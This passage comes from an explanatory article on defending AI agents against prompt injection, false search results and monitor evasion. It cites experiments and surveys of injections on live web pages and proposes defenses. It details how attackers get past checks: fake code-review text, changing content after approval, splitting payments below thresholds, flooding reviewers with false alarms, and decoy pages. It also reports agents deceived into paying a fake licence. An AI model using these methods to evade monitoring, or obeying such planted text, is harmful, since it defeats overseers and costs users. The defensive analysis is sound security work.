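The gap also exists in products that people use. When the description of a proposed code change included text that looked like the result of reading the code, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could each be led to accept the change without reading the code itself. All three asked the user for approval first, but their explanations relied on the same false result.

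Ordinary code could do some of these checks instead of the model. The agent's software has its own list of the tools it has run, so before accepting a code change it could confirm that the agent fetched the code. It could also read a comment's author directly from the record. These checks take almost no computation, but they wouldn't catch a false account number in an invoice, because every field in the invoice's record is genuine.

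### Search results that agree with each other

An attacker who can influence search results doesn't need to imitate anything. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had five agents judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages and varied how many of the passages were false.

| False passages out of ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
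| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

These percentages leave out cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do much better. But the results are a reason not to judge a claim by how many passages support it, since one false passage caused most of the damage.

Tone was also a poor guide to what was true. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal, academic ones (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%). In another test, agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously and 6.8% when the same claims were worded confidently. An attacker could therefore weaken an agent's belief in something true by making it sound uncertain.

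The agents in these tests had no second source to consult, but real agents often have one. The remedy is to decide in advance which source to rely on for important questions, so that an agent can use search results to find possible answers without relying on them to authorise a payment.

### Changes after the check

An approval covers only the version of an input that was checked. If a monitor opens a web page, approves it and then lets the agent open the same address, the agent may receive a different page. The agent should therefore read the copy that the monitor examined.

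A server can also change its list of tools after the user has approved the original ones. The agent's software can detect this by storing a fingerprint of each approved description, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the code changes, the software can ask for approval again. Comparing fingerprints takes almost no computation. However, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the tool still does the same thing, because the program behind the description runs on someone else's server.

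Fingerprints are less useful for web pages, where a new advertisement or a clock would trigger a fresh check. An operator might check such pages once a week instead. A change made at a random time would then go unchecked for three and a half days on average, but an attacker who knew the schedule could make the change just after a check and have a full week before the next one. Checking at random times removes that guaranteed week, though some gaps between checks will be longer than a week.

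Some actions also keep running after they are approved. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, the system checks permission when a command starts but does not check any background process it leaves running. The same applies to a job that the agent schedules for the middle of the night. An operator can have the system stop leftover processes when a task ends, treat scheduling a job as a consequential action, and check what the job will do.

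*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a weakness in systems that ask a person to approve a request but carry it out automatically if nobody answers within a set time. A risky request that arrives on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit may go through before anyone returns to work. The remedy is to reject requests that get no answer and allow more time for riskier ones, although some legitimate work will then wait until Monday. The researchers used a language model to produce the list of 193 threats that includes this one, and an expert then reviewed the list. It doesn't measure how often each threat occurs.

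### Harm divided into harmless parts

A check that judges each action separately can approve every part of an attack. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists this as a way agents fail and gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive data, sends it elsewhere and then deletes the traces. Agents have legitimate reasons to read files, send messages and delete logs, so the harm may be visible only in the sequence. Looking at the whole sequence can help. AgentSentry stopped far fewer attacks on long tasks when it tested each step without tracking influence from one step to the next.

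An attacker can avoid checks by splitting a payment into small invoices. Suppose an agent checks only invoices over $33, and a fraudster sends 200 invoices for $30 each. The agent checks none of them and pays $6,000. The operator can instead keep a running total for each supplier and check when the total since the last check exceeds $33. The second invoice then triggers a check. If the fraudster uses 200 company names, the operator also needs a combined total for all new suppliers. Honest suppliers who send many small invoices will face more checks, so the operator has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

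Dividing an attack among several agents makes it harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows three tools for one agent and four for another, but never the full sequence of eleven that results when the first agent's work triggers the second's. A person could approve both without knowing what the combination does. Auto mode's review of everything a second agent did is one remedy. More generally, a monitor has to receive the actions of every agent working on a task, in order, along with the original request. That monitor is then subject to the weaknesses that come with reading long inputs.

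### Using up the checking budget

An attacker can also leave the checks in place and trigger more flags than the defenders can investigate. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 flags a day and normally receives 40, so it investigates them all. If an attacker triggers 960 false alarms on the day of an attack, the team has 1,000 flags. If it picks 50 at random, it has only a 5% chance of investigating the one raised by the real attack.

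The team can protect itself from a flood of flags by reserving part of its investigation budget for each source. If ten sources each get five investigations and normally produce about four flags, a flood from one doesn't affect checks on the other nine. This fails if the attacker controls many sources or hides the real attack within the flood. When the budget runs out, the system should therefore hold any consequential actions still waiting for a check. An attacker can then delay work but can't get an action approved by causing a backlog.

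People become less reliable before they run out of time. In Anthropic's study, testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session. An attacker might exploit this decline by making an agent ask many harmless questions before a dangerous one, although the study didn't test this.

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured how much work false leads create for an agent. They built 11 websites, each with a deliberate security flaw, and asked agents to find a secret text by exploiting it. Without decoys, six models found the secret in 41% of attempts. The researchers then added one decoy at a time, leaving the real flaw and its solution unchanged. The decoys included links to fake administration pages and messages falsely confirming a result. Some were visible, while others were in hidden text, comments or metadata.

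Agents that still found the secret typically took 20 more turns and used 2,000 more reasoning tokens. For Gemma-4 31B, one false error page added 39 turns to a solution that normally took about 10, although the model still succeeded every time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes the whole history every time, the total processed rises from 55,000 tokens to about 1.2 million. Reusing earlier computation would reduce this work, but a monitor that checks every turn would still have almost five times as many checks to make.

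How the agent responded to a decoy mattered more than whether it found one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited decoys in 57% of runs, the most of the three fully tested models, but it succeeded about as often in those runs (87%) as in the others (85%). GPT-OSS 120B spent about 14 steps on decoy pages, compared with 4 for the other two models, and succeeded in 28% of the runs where it visited a decoy and 65% of those where it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because an agent that is already struggling is more likely to follow a false lead.

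Golinelli and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, limiting how long an agent may pursue a lead that produces no supporting evidence, then returning it to its original goal. Successful attempts without decoys mostly took 10 to 30 turns, and failed ones had medians of 55 to 80. A limit slightly above 30 turns would therefore stop many attempts that would fail, but it would also stop an agent that was about to recover from a decoy.

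Zhan and colleagues used false links to trap agents in loops. The agents followed references between scientific papers, with a limit of ten tool calls, and some references led to invented papers that cited each other. GPT-4o entered a trap in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Most agents wasted about half their steps. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and escaping false links are independent abilities, but five agents are too few to establish this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to false content and also entered the fewest traps among the agents that regularly followed links. Software can break a simple loop by recording which pages the agent has visited, but this doesn't help if every link leads to a new page.

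Google found a real website that tries something similar by directing AI readers to a separate page that never stops sending text. Limiting each page's size and loading time solves this, but the monitor and the agent need the same limits. If the monitor stops after 50,000 tokens and the agent reads 100,000, the agent reads 50,000 tokens that the monitor never checked.

### How common these attacks are

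Most of these gaps are better documented in experiments than in real attacks. The best counts come from the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 archive, or about one page in 124,000. If a model followed 8% of those injections, the highest rate in their tests, an agent reading pages at random would obey one about every 1.5 million pages. But agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker can place a page where a particular search will find it.

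Many of the injections weren't aimed at the agent's user. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve the reputation of a person, product or website. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases, which shows that site owners copied much of the text from one another or from common sources.

Google searched several versions of a similar archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It also found pranks, attempts to influence recommendations, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. On a small number of pages, attackers tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but their methods were simple and Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and sophisticated because agents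 can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found pages written to make agents with payment tools send money, and one that seemed designed to find out which AI systems would respond. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

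These searches can't show how common the other attacks are. All three looked for familiar phrases used in planted instructions, so they would miss data injection, false search results and changed account numbers. They also didn't cover private email or company documents, and Google left out most social media. An increase in simple injections is therefore weak evidence of whether more careful attackers are active.

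False alarms were a problem here too. Only about half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found were real injections, and most of Google's initial matches came from harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection. Google dealt with this in stages, using a phrase search first, then a language model, then people. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also reported injections on live websites, including the first it had seen aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. A detector that flags any text addressed to an AI would falsely flag the notice at the top of Unit 42's article, which tells AI agents not to follow the examples below it.

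*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, reports tests of two real attack campaigns on agents using 26 different models. In the first campaign, attackers pushed a fake documentation site up the search results for a software package and used hidden text and metadata to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. In a test environment with no real money, agents using four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

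The second campaign used a fake site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the fake site as the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted it as genuine when it appeared among other web sources that didn't include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake one.

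A trusted reference was enough in that test, but someone has to supply it before the agent reaches the false site. The licence scam needs a different remedy, because there may be no genuine page to compare it with. Zscaler had deliberately given the agent no spending limit. Requiring a person to approve every payment to a new seller would create a chance to stop a $3 purchase like this one, but the seller's page would look like ordinary documentation to anyone who opened it.
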